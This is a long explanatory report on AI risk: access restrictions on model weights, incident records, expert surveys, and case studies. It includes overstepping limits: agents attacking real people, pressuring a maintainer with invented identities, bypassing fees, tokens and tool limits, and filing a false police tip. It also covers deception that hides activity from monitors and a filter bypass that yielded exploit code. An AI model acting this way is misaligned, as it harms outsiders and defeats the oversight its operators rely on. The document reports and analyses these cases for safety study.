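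On June 12, 2026, a few days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's filters. According to Tom's Hardware, they got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the flaws it had seen in a demonstration as minor, relatively simple and already known, and said other public models could find them without a workaround.

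This argument from marginal risk is reasonable if the facts are right. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the total risk can still grow step by step if every developer may release whatever its rivals already offer.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that, according to Tom's Hardware, blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted its order on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that access returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. If Anthropic had published the weights, neither the order nor the new filter could have affected the copies people already had.

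The episode is also a good reason not to depend on hosted models. The company said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and all of them lost it on the evening the order arrived, including anyone using it to defend a network. A hospital running an open model on its own computers could have kept using it.

### The current US position

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration studied dual-use models with widely available weights. According to Toh and Jain, it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor the models and respond as their abilities grew.

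President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that sets up a voluntary review of the most capable models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order then envisions a limited release to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This closely resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

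According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, open-weight models were exempt from the review as of August 2026, but officials told AI companies that they were considering including these models. In July, Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that a senior official did not rule out further action on China-related concerns about such models.

The exemption for open models is odd from a safety point of view, because a review before release is most useful for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. The practical explanation is that Chinese companies make many of the best open models and have little reason to volunteer for an American review. The government has few other options once a model is out. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they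 publish them, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

### The case against restriction

The best known of several serious arguments against restriction is that defenders lose tools, and there is a precedent for this in export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added software for breaking into computers to its list. Happe and colleagues report that the rules hindered ordinary security work, such as sharing information about flaws across borders and paying foreigners who report them. After protests from researchers and software companies between 2015 and 2017, the United States declined to apply the rules as first written, and the member states narrowed them.

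Open models have particular advantages for defenders. Tse and colleagues note that a security team can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on its own computers, which matters if the team can't send sensitive data to an outside company. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings and imitate an attacker more realistically.

Supporters of restriction can rightly argue that it gives approved defenders a head start, whereas an open release gives attackers access on the same day. The small firm with the payment program would probably not be approved, and neither would most hospitals. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that only US organisations with government approval could use Mythos 5. Restriction therefore protects large organisations better than small ones, unless the large ones repair software that everyone uses.

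Another objection is that attackers will use open models anyway. DeepSeek built R1, which it released openly in January 2025, despite strict limits on the chips it could buy. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, takes this as evidence that export controls and access restrictions can't by themselves stop capable models from appearing. Gomes also points out that some hosted services let customers adapt a model, and that researchers have used one to weaken a closed model's safeguards, which suggests that restricting downloads deals with only part of the problem.

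The objection is strong where an equal open model already exists, since restriction then prevents almost nothing. It is weaker for a model that is well ahead of the rest, because a lead of several months may be enough time to repair the most important software. Toh and Jain also answer the point about adaptation by arguing that a company that hosts a model can detect a customer who is weakening its safeguards and cut that customer off. Attackers already use open models partly because earlier models were released openly. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

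Gomes mainly argues that restriction moves AI use to places where nobody can oversee it. People who can't get a model legally may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unapproved tools. US authorities broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had banned.

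These figures show that people evade bans, but they don't show that restricting weights reduces oversight overall. The employees in the survey hid their use from their employers, but the companies that ran the tools could still log it. Downloaded weights are harder to oversee because their developer can't see how they are used. Gomes accepts that open weights allow people to remove safeguards and use models without supervision. But if people who lose access to weights can get subsidised access to a monitored service, Gomes expects more of them to stay where auditors can see them than if they had no alternative. That seems right, and it supports making restricted systems affordable as much as it supports opening them. Gomes would prefer to distribute weights widely and build safeguards into the chips that run them, but governments would first have to solve problems such as older chips that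 lack the safeguards.

The objection about power is harder to answer, because if only a few companies may run the best models, those companies and their governments decide who benefits. Gomes cites a 2024 finding that only 30 countries hosted public cloud services with the specialised chips that AI needs, and an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of such chips. Most countries can't train a leading model, so adapting an open one is among their few ways to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. Open models also let people build tools for languages that large companies neglect.

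Toh and Jain would keep most of these benefits by restricting only the most capable systems. Their proposal has three tiers: freely available models for learning, research models whose users must identify themselves as the capability rises, and leading models that only vetted organisations may use. Independent bodies would set the boundaries, so a company could not restrict a model merely to protect its sales. The proposal would still limit the most valuable systems to a few organisations and give regulators power over who may have them. But publishing the weights of a very large model doesn't give a poor country the computers to run it either.

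No study has measured how many attacks restriction prevents or how many open models help defenders prevent. In the invented example, restriction prevents 55 attacks a year, so an open release would be better overall if it helped defenders stop more than 55 additional attacks a year. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a restricted model later but can't close an open one. While the real figures are unknown, this is a good reason to start with restricted access when a model is the first to have a severely dangerous ability, but not to keep it restricted for years after open models have caught up.

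### Which harms depend on access

Restricting access affects malicious use the most, because it changes how many people use a model, how many of them mean harm and how many get past the safeguards. It does much less to prevent side effects. The bank that lost a server was already an approved customer, so checking customers more thoroughly would not have helped. The bank's risk of side effects may even be higher than an ordinary user's if the model's owner lifts some safeguards for approved customers. The owner's staff run similar risks when they use a new model before anyone outside has tried it, and later cases include incidents inside AI companies.

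Open release affects accidents in other ways. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it, and that standard tests often miss the change. A hospital that adapted an open model to its own records might never find out that it had weakened the safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to many products, whose makers might not install a correction. A company that hosts its model can correct it for all users at once, but a harmful update can reach them just as quickly, as happened with GPT-4o.

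Overreliance depends more on whether people can check a model's work than on how they got access to it. The firm that trusted a clean report could have made the same mistake with an open tool, a public service or an internal one. Approved users are more likely to be professionals with the time and training to check, but experienced pilots and radiologists also made errors by relying on machines. Filters can also cause disuse if a security team gets so many answers from the weaker model that it stops using the tool.

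Restricting a system changes who finds out about its failures. When a public chatbot flatters users or an open model breaks a program, many outsiders can notice and complain. When an internal agent takes down a server, the company that owns it may be the only one that knows, and it decides whether to tell anyone. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers give auditors full access before a release. Auditors could also examine a model that stays inside the company, but a few auditors working for a few weeks will try far fewer things than a million users.

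## Incident records and expert surveys

The AI Incident Database is one of the main public records of harm involving AI. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, describes it as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the database's editors recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The count can rise without AI systems becoming more dangerous to use. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, for example, the number of incidents per use fell.

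The date when editors add an incident is also only a rough guide to when it happened. They added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 in the next three months, but Atherton (2026) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that some of these happened in earlier months. The second batch includes a cluster of reports from Kosovo and several incidents with self-driving vehicles. Atherton (2026) explains that such clusters can appear when editors work through older reporting or return to earlier research.

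### What the database counts

An automatic classifier has sorted 988 of the incidents using Slattery and colleagues' scheme. It labelled 560 (57%) unintentional and 416 (42%) intentional. It also gave each incident one main type. The most common were malicious actors (283 incidents, 29%), failures or limitations of AI systems (261, 26%), and discrimination and toxic content (219).

The share of intentional incidents is much larger than the share of malicious ones because "intentional" here covers any expected result of pursuing a goal. At least 133 of the intentional incidents are outside the malicious category. Quoting the 42% as the share of malicious use would overstate that share by nearly half.

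Most recorded malicious use is fairly ordinary crime. Of the 283 incidents, 193 involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, 84 involve disinformation, surveillance or large-scale influence, and only six involve cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm.

Of the 261 incidents classed as system failures, 253 involve a system that was not capable or robust enough for its job. The other eight fall under the rest of that category, which includes systems that pursue goals of their own. The database has no category for side effects, so it can't show how common they are. If the bank's outage had made the news, the classifier would probably have labeled it a lack of robustness.

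According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of intentional incidents rose every year between 2021 and 2025, as did the share involving fraud and manipulation, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of all reported incidents.

A falling share of failures does not mean that AI systems fail less often. If failures rose from 50 to 60 a year while frauds rose from 50 to 140, failures would fall from 50% to 30% of the total. Fake videos may also be easier to report than other harms, since journalists can show them to readers.

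### Two counts of overreliance

The classifier assigned at most 40 of the 988 incidents, or 4%, to economic and environmental harm and human-computer interaction combined. The second type includes overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* reports a much higher figure from the same database, 147 of 1,339 incidents, or 11%.

The difference probably comes mostly from the question asked about each incident. The classifier had to choose one main type, so a lawyer's filing of cases invented by a chatbot may count as false information rather than overreliance. For the higher figure, researchers gave three language models each incident's title and description and asked only whether it involved overreliance. They counted the incident if all three answers were yes.

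Their instructions excluded malicious use, including scams that use a cloned voice to deceive someone. They also excluded technical failures in which human oversight played no part. These exclusions keep the count from mixing different kinds of incidents, but they also separate overreliance from malicious use by definition, so the result can't show how often an attacker succeeds because a victim trusts a machine too much.

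One of the researchers labelled 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 78. The published accuracy figures imply that the researcher confirmed about 26 of the 37 incidents the models had labelled as overreliance, and found about 11 more among the other 63.

If the same error rates held for the whole database, about 103 of the 147 incidents would be correctly labelled, but the models would have missed about 208 others, for a total of about 311, or 23% of the database. This is a rough estimate based on one person's judgments. The check is also described inconsistently: the models labelled half of the sample positive according to the description, but 37 according to the results. The researchers consider the labels good enough to describe trends but want more checking before anyone compares categories. Even so, overreliance seems likely to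 play a part in between a tenth and a quarter of recorded incidents, far more than in the single-label count.

### What goes unrecorded

AI companies can also search their own logs for malicious use, ban the accounts responsible and publish their findings. These threat reports can include details of an attack that no newspaper has, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common attacks are. A company that doubled its monitoring might ban twice as many accounts even if its customers' behavior hadn't changed.

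Each company also sees only how its own service is used. If a criminal asks one company's model to write a threatening letter and another's to translate it, both companies may fail to notice anything wrong. Company logs also exclude any use of open-weight models on private computers. This gap is unlikely to be small, since criminals already favour such models for some purposes.

The two kinds of record have opposite gaps. A company may see a customer write malicious code without learning whether an attack succeeded. A hospital that has been hacked may not know that the intruder used AI, and it may prefer not to publicise the break-in. This could help explain why the incident database has so few cyberattacks.

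Overreliance is even harder to record because the person who relies too much on a machine usually doesn't know it. The firm that shipped the flawed payment program would learn of its mistake only if someone exploited or reported the flaw, and might then blame the programmer instead of the clean report. Suppose fraud and overreliance each cause 1,000 harmful events, and newspapers report 20% of the frauds but only 2% of the overreliance cases. The record would then contain 200 frauds and 20 cases of overreliance.

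Intent is difficult to judge from a news report. An older set of labels in the AI Incident Database classifies 72 of 100 incidents as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. The newer classifier labeled only about 1% of its incidents as having unclear or mixed intent. The two sets cover different incidents, but the drop from 24% to 1% suggests that the newer labels involve a good deal of guesswork.

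A small test gives some support for using language models to classify incidents. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two specialists separately classified ten incidents and then agreed on a final answer for each. On the labels for who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when it arose, all eight language models tested matched the final answers better than the specialists had matched each other.

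However, the test scored those three labels together, and the one for timing is easy, since 97% of the 988 incidents happened after deployment. The specialists also worked only from the incident reports, so they could agree with each other and still be wrong about what the person meant to do. They agreed much less about how serious the harm was, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A ranking of past incidents by severity would therefore be even less reliable than a count by intent.

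### How experts rank the risks

Records of past incidents provide little information about harms that have not happened yet. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

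For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They considered one future in which organisations add no new measures against AI risks and another in which they take practical, cost-effective ones.

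Malicious use came near the top. On average, the experts gave cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm a 21% chance of reaching the catastrophic level without new measures, and a 12% chance with practical measures. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, 27% chose cyberattacks and weapons, more than chose any other risk.

Overreliance ranked 20th for expected severity but eighth among the top concerns. This may be partly because only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, while everyone could name it as a concern. The researchers also suggest that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't measure. One expert worried that overreliance "evolves silently" and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. A scale based on deaths, dollars and similar measures may well not capture that kind of harm.

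Ordinary system failure, meaning a lack of capability or robustness, was not in either top five. The experts were more worried about systems that act against human goals. They put the chance of catastrophe from such systems at about 17% without new measures and 9% with them.

Experts gave the highest chance of catastrophe, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at hacking. The definition of this risk covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failure. The survey therefore can't show whether experts fear intended or unintended harm more, because one of the risks they fear most includes both.

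These probabilities are probably too high. The researchers note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. Some experts may also have misread the scale. In two of the published comments, on cyberattacks and on scams, experts justify high ratings by saying that losses already exceed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, but the threshold was actually $100 billion. The order of the risks seems more trustworthy than the percentages, though the top few scores are too close to rank with confidence.

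### Whom the experts hold responsible

The experts also rated how responsible different groups are for dealing with each risk. For nearly every risk, they gave developers of general-purpose AI a typical score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and they rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as highly. They judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable but gave them at most moderate responsibility.

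The experts agreed especially strongly that developers should address malicious use and system safety. The survey did not ask who deserves the blame for these risks. The experts reasoned that a developer can act before the harm occurs and for all users at once. One compared AI developers to social media platforms, which can do more about false stories than the people who share them.

Some experts disagreed. One gave governance bodies a low score for fraud, arguing that they are no more responsible for AI risks than judges are for crimes, since their job is to hold others to account. Another, writing about people who hand decisions over to AI, considered the user primarily responsible. The survey combined obligation, ability and causal influence in a single score, so experts who agreed on the facts could still give different answers. For instance, a regulator might have a strong duty to prevent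 fraud without having caused any.

### What large companies acknowledge

For *Unmitigated?*, published in October 2026, some of the same researchers examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They looked for any statement that recognised one of the 24 risks, whether or not the company described a response. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimate that this rises to 62% among the largest 1,000.

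Of the 100 largest companies, 35% acknowledged the risk of cyberattacks and weapons, 18% a lack of capability or robustness, and 6% overreliance. Across all the risks, the researchers found no correlation between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it. Companies in more vulnerable sectors mentioned more of the risks that applied to them, but even companies in sectors that experts called extremely vulnerable to a risk failed to mention it 77% of the time.

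Companies did not appear more likely to acknowledge risks for which experts held them more responsible. Experts rated the responsibility of companies that deploy AI for overreliance at an average of 4.1 out of 5, yet only 6% of the deployers among the 100 largest companies mentioned overreliance. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among those 100 companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment.

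A company may manage a risk without writing about it, and mentioning a risk does not prove that the company has done anything about it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it was for. The sample omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange.

### Where the rankings and records disagree

The table compares the three sources. The figures for cyberattacks and overreliance in its second column come from subtracting the published categories.

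| Risk | Recorded incidents, out of 988 | Experts' view | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 6 | Among the most severe, and the most common top concern | 35% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | Outside the top five for both severity and concern | 29% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 84 | Third most common top concern | 12% |
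| Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | Outside the top five for both | 18% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | At most 40 as the main type | 20th for severity, eighth for concern | 6% |

The incident database and the experts' list differ most on cyberattacks and weapons, which are rare in the database but near the top of the list. Both could be accurate, because the database counts past events while the experts were judging how bad future ones could be. For example, one attack that cost $100 billion would do as much financial damage as 100,000 frauds of $1 million each.

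The absence of a catastrophe so far is also only weak evidence against the experts' estimate. If the risk is constant, a 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, which leaves an 87% chance of three years without a catastrophe. Three such years would also be likely if the true risk were a tenth as large, so the record can't confirm the experts' figure either.

Ordinary failures, by contrast, are the largest single group of recorded incidents, but experts do not rank them among the gravest dangers. That is reasonable for a list of possible catastrophes, and Google DeepMind makes a similar argument for setting mistakes aside in its safety plan. But it would be a bad reason for a hospital or bank to spend less on testing, since the AI harm they are most likely to face in a given year probably comes from a system that doesn't work properly.

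Companies agree with the experts more about cyberattacks than about most severe risks, perhaps because companies can be the victims. US public companies must already describe how they manage cybersecurity risk, so adding a sentence about AI takes little effort. Far fewer companies mention disinformation, which does more of its damage to people outside the company.

Overreliance ranks low on every list except the experts' concerns and the count based on asking about it directly. In the experiments, radiologists, physicians and programmers often missed a machine's errors, and none of those misses would have made the news, so the low rankings don't show that overreliance is rare. A company could measure its own rate as the experimenters did, by putting known errors into a tool's output and counting how many its staff catch.

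## Cases that fit more than one category

Incident databases usually give each event one main type, but investigators who study an event in detail often find several kinds of failure. They did so for a ship that ran aground in 1995 and a car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Two cases from 2026 are even harder to classify, because AI agents with legitimate tasks acted against outsiders although no user meant harm.

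### The *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995. Its autopilot used satellite positions from a GPS receiver. Within about an hour, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed without accounting for drift caused by wind and current. The receiver signaled the change only with a brief beep and a few small letters on its display, and the autopilot kept using the estimates as if they were satellite positions. About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

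The officers had several chances to notice the error, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship had a second navigation device, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land, but the officers plotted their hourly positions from GPS and treated Loran-C as a backup. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. The error had reached 17 miles by 10:25 p.m., which is hard to reconcile with his testimony.

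At 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. He assumed it was the buoy, although glare on the water kept him from seeing it. When the captain asked about the buoy, the chief officer said the ship had passed it but did not mention that nobody had seen it. Lookouts later reported a yellow light and several red ones to the second officer, who acknowledged the reports and did nothing more.

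The captain phoned or visited the bridge two to four times in each watch and looked at the ship's progress on the chart and the radar's map display. Both depended on the GPS data, so checking them more often would not have revealed the error.

Everyone on the bridge wanted to reach Boston safely, and the NTSB named overreliance as part of the probable cause. The remedy for overreliance would be to require officers to compare each position with an independent source. The NTSB also blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge system, which come close to abuse of automation if managers and designers gave little thought to how officers would supervise it. The remedies for these would be better training, a loud alarm that continues until someone responds, and an autopilot that rejects estimated positions. The alarm seems the most useful, because it would not have depended on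 officers already suspecting a fault. "Side effect" fits poorly, because the autopilot failed at its task of keeping the ship on its route.

### The Uber crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found in its 2019 report that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

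The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency brake, but Uber's engineers had disabled it whenever their software was driving. They had also programmed the software to wait one second before an emergency manoeuvre, because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. Zwetsloot and Dafoe blame commercial pressure for the disabled brake. The NTSB put more emphasis on technical conflicts between the two systems and on Uber's inadequate safety culture. These explanations are compatible, since a company under commercial pressure may well resolve a technical conflict by disabling one of the systems.

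Uber relied on a safety driver to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

Nobody wanted to hurt a pedestrian, but at least four labels fit.

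- The driver's inattention looks like complacency, as in the laboratory experiments, and the remedy is to track drivers' eyes or put a second person in the car.
- Leaving one person to watch a car that usually drove well is abuse of automation. Managers should have asked how long anyone can stay alert in that job.
- Switching off a brake that might have helped is disuse, but by engineers rather than by the driver. The remedy is to reduce false alarms without giving up the protection.
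- If competition pushed Uber to take the risk, the crash also has a structural cause, which calls for rules that bind Uber's rivals too.

The choice of label can affect who takes the blame. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

### A hacking test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven AI models. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

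AISI's staff wanted to measure how well the models could hack. They allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. They neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor forbade it. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents did similar things in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

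Malicious use is the wrong label, since AISI wanted an attack only on a simulated network. "Side effect" fits better, but the deception in AISI's test was a means to the agent's goal. The robot that breaks a vase gains nothing from the breakage and would do just as well if the vase were elsewhere, whereas the agent was trying to use the maintainer because getting the code accepted was part of its plan for reaching the data. An agent that needs to deceive someone will also look for ways around whatever prevents it.

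Google DeepMind's misalignment category seems closer, but it requires the system to "know" that it is causing harm. AISI and Anthropic both published investigations of this on October 23. When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

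This probably counts as knowledge by Google DeepMind's broad standard, since the model could produce the relevant fact when asked. But the replays were simulations, so a model that called its targets simulated was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, which seems sensible because in July the model had reasoned the same way about real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

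Anthropic had already changed how it classified some similar incidents. On July 30 it described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Anthropic first considered these cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth case and concluded that the behaviour in the first three was misaligned. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

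The models in those three cases seem to have understood their situations differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers replayed the case with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. An unreleased research model first thought the internet was a replica, then realised that it was real and stopped, although in most replays the model carried on. Mythos 5 stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence. An outsider whose system was under attack could hardly have told whether the model was reckless or had misunderstood what it was permitted to do.

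Overreliance also played a part. Anthropic's investigators at first trusted the models' own explanations too much. In the September study, an automatic monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the attack because it also relied on the model's account, and so classified the surroundings as simulated. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and acknowledged that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. This resembles complacency, but in an institution rather than a single operator.

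The agents' actions began on July 25, but nobody was watching the tests as they ran. AISI noticed the actions on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

Misalignment requires changes in training, side effects require limits on what an agent can reach, and overreliance requires monitoring that does not depend on the model's account of itself. AISI could not retrain Anthropic's model, but it could do the other two. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. These measures protect outsiders whether the model is confused or reckless, so AISI could act without first choosing a label.

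### A false tip and other actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of action that Claude took in evaluations and in the company's own work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

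*Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's staff wanted to test Claude or get some work done, and nobody asked for a false tip. If the model mistook the form for part of an exercise, the tip was a mistake in Google DeepMind's sense, or a side effect in the older sense. The remedy is to keep tests away from live websites, and Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An agent that works around a fee or an access token is harder to excuse, because the barrier is a sign that the owner has not given permission. The remedy in that case is to train agents to stop and ask.

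The false tip required no dangerous capability. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and anyone who can fill in a web form could have done the same. No one could have predicted it from a hacking test, and restricting access to the most capable models would not have prevented it.

The delay suggests weak human monitoring, but complacency may not have been the cause. For its September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what its models did. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Reading that many at one minute each would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work. Staff therefore have to depend on automatic filters, and a filter designed to find break-ins could easily miss one false form. This creates a new risk of overreliance, since people may take a scan that finds nothing as proof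 that nothing happened.

The two months also include the delay in noticing the tip and the delay in telling the police. Better monitoring could shorten the first, but only a deadline for telling the people affected would shorten the second.

### From single cases to rates

One case is enough to show that a path to harm exists. AISI's test shows that a trained model can deceive outsiders without being told to, and the *Royal Majesty* case shows that several trained officers can miss the same fault for more than a day.

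Single cases can't show how often such things happen, and the 2026 figures are easy to misread. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic's four break-ins involved seven runs among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The two figures hardly conflict, because most of those transcripts came from work that gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, while AISI set a difficult hacking task with internet access and no filters. Neither figure can be used to predict how often an agent doing routine work, such as booking meetings, would attack a third party.

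AISI's runs were not independent of each other either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so one agent's behaviour may have raised the count for others. This also affects the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which went out of bounds in only 1 of 35 runs.

Accident reports are also a biased sample, because the NTSB studies ships that run aground and not voyages on which an officer spots a bad position in time. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need to count those voyages too.

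### Sorting harm by the operator's intent

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classifies harm from AI agents as intentional if a malicious operator deploys an agent to cause it, and unintentional if the operator did not seek it. The paper uses "operator" for the person or organisation that deploys the agent and holds the account, whereas automation researchers use the word for whoever runs or watches the machine. On the *Royal Majesty*, the operator would be the cruise line in the first sense and the officer on watch in the second.

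The scheme lists three sources of unintentional harm. An agent may misinterpret its goal or pursue it too far, an operator may set up the task badly, or something the agent reads may redirect it. The table applies the scheme to all four cases, although the scheme was designed for AI agents, not for autopilots or cars.

| Case | What the operator wanted | Other labels that fit | Result under the scheme |
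|---|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty* | A safe voyage | Overreliance, perhaps abuse of automation | Unintentional, but a loose cable is not among the three sources |
| Uber crash | To develop a self-driving car | Complacency, disuse, abuse of automation, structural risk | Unintentional, even if engineers accepted a known danger |
| AISI test | To measure hacking ability | Misalignment, partly a side effect, overreliance | Unintentional, although the agent used deception as a means |
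| Real websites | To test Claude or use it for work | Side effect or mistake, perhaps misalignment | Unintentional |

The scheme classifies all four cases the same way. It correctly separates them from crime, but it doesn't distinguish an unlucky operator from a reckless one, or help anyone choose between a louder alarm and a second driver. Chocron and colleagues state explicitly that their distinction concerns neither the severity of the harm nor who is responsible.

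Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it. A victim can see what an agent does but not who runs it, while the company that hosts the model has records of the account but can't see the victim. To connect the two, an authorised investigator places a "canary", a distinctive piece of text, where the agent will read it, and the company searches its logs from that short period for the text. An unusual reference code is enough if the operator is not trying to hide. A malicious operator could strip out such codes before they reach the model, so the investigator has to build the canary into information that the agent needs for its task.

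The operator's intent therefore affects how hard an agent is to trace, but in AISI's test the agent invented identities and edited its earlier activity to look harmless even though AISI had no wish to hide. A simple code in a reply from the maintainer would probably still have made the agent traceable, because a hosted model can't read the reply without leaving a record in its owner's logs. Despite AISI's good intentions, the maintainer had to treat the agent as an attacker to protect the project.

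Tracing would have been harder in Philadelphia. An agent that fills in a form once may never read a reply, so the police would have had to put a code on the page before the agent arrived, and they would have needed a reason to suspect that an AI agent had sent the tip. The method also depends on the model owner's logs, so it could help to trace a careless company that uses a hosted service, but not a criminal running a downloaded open-weight model.
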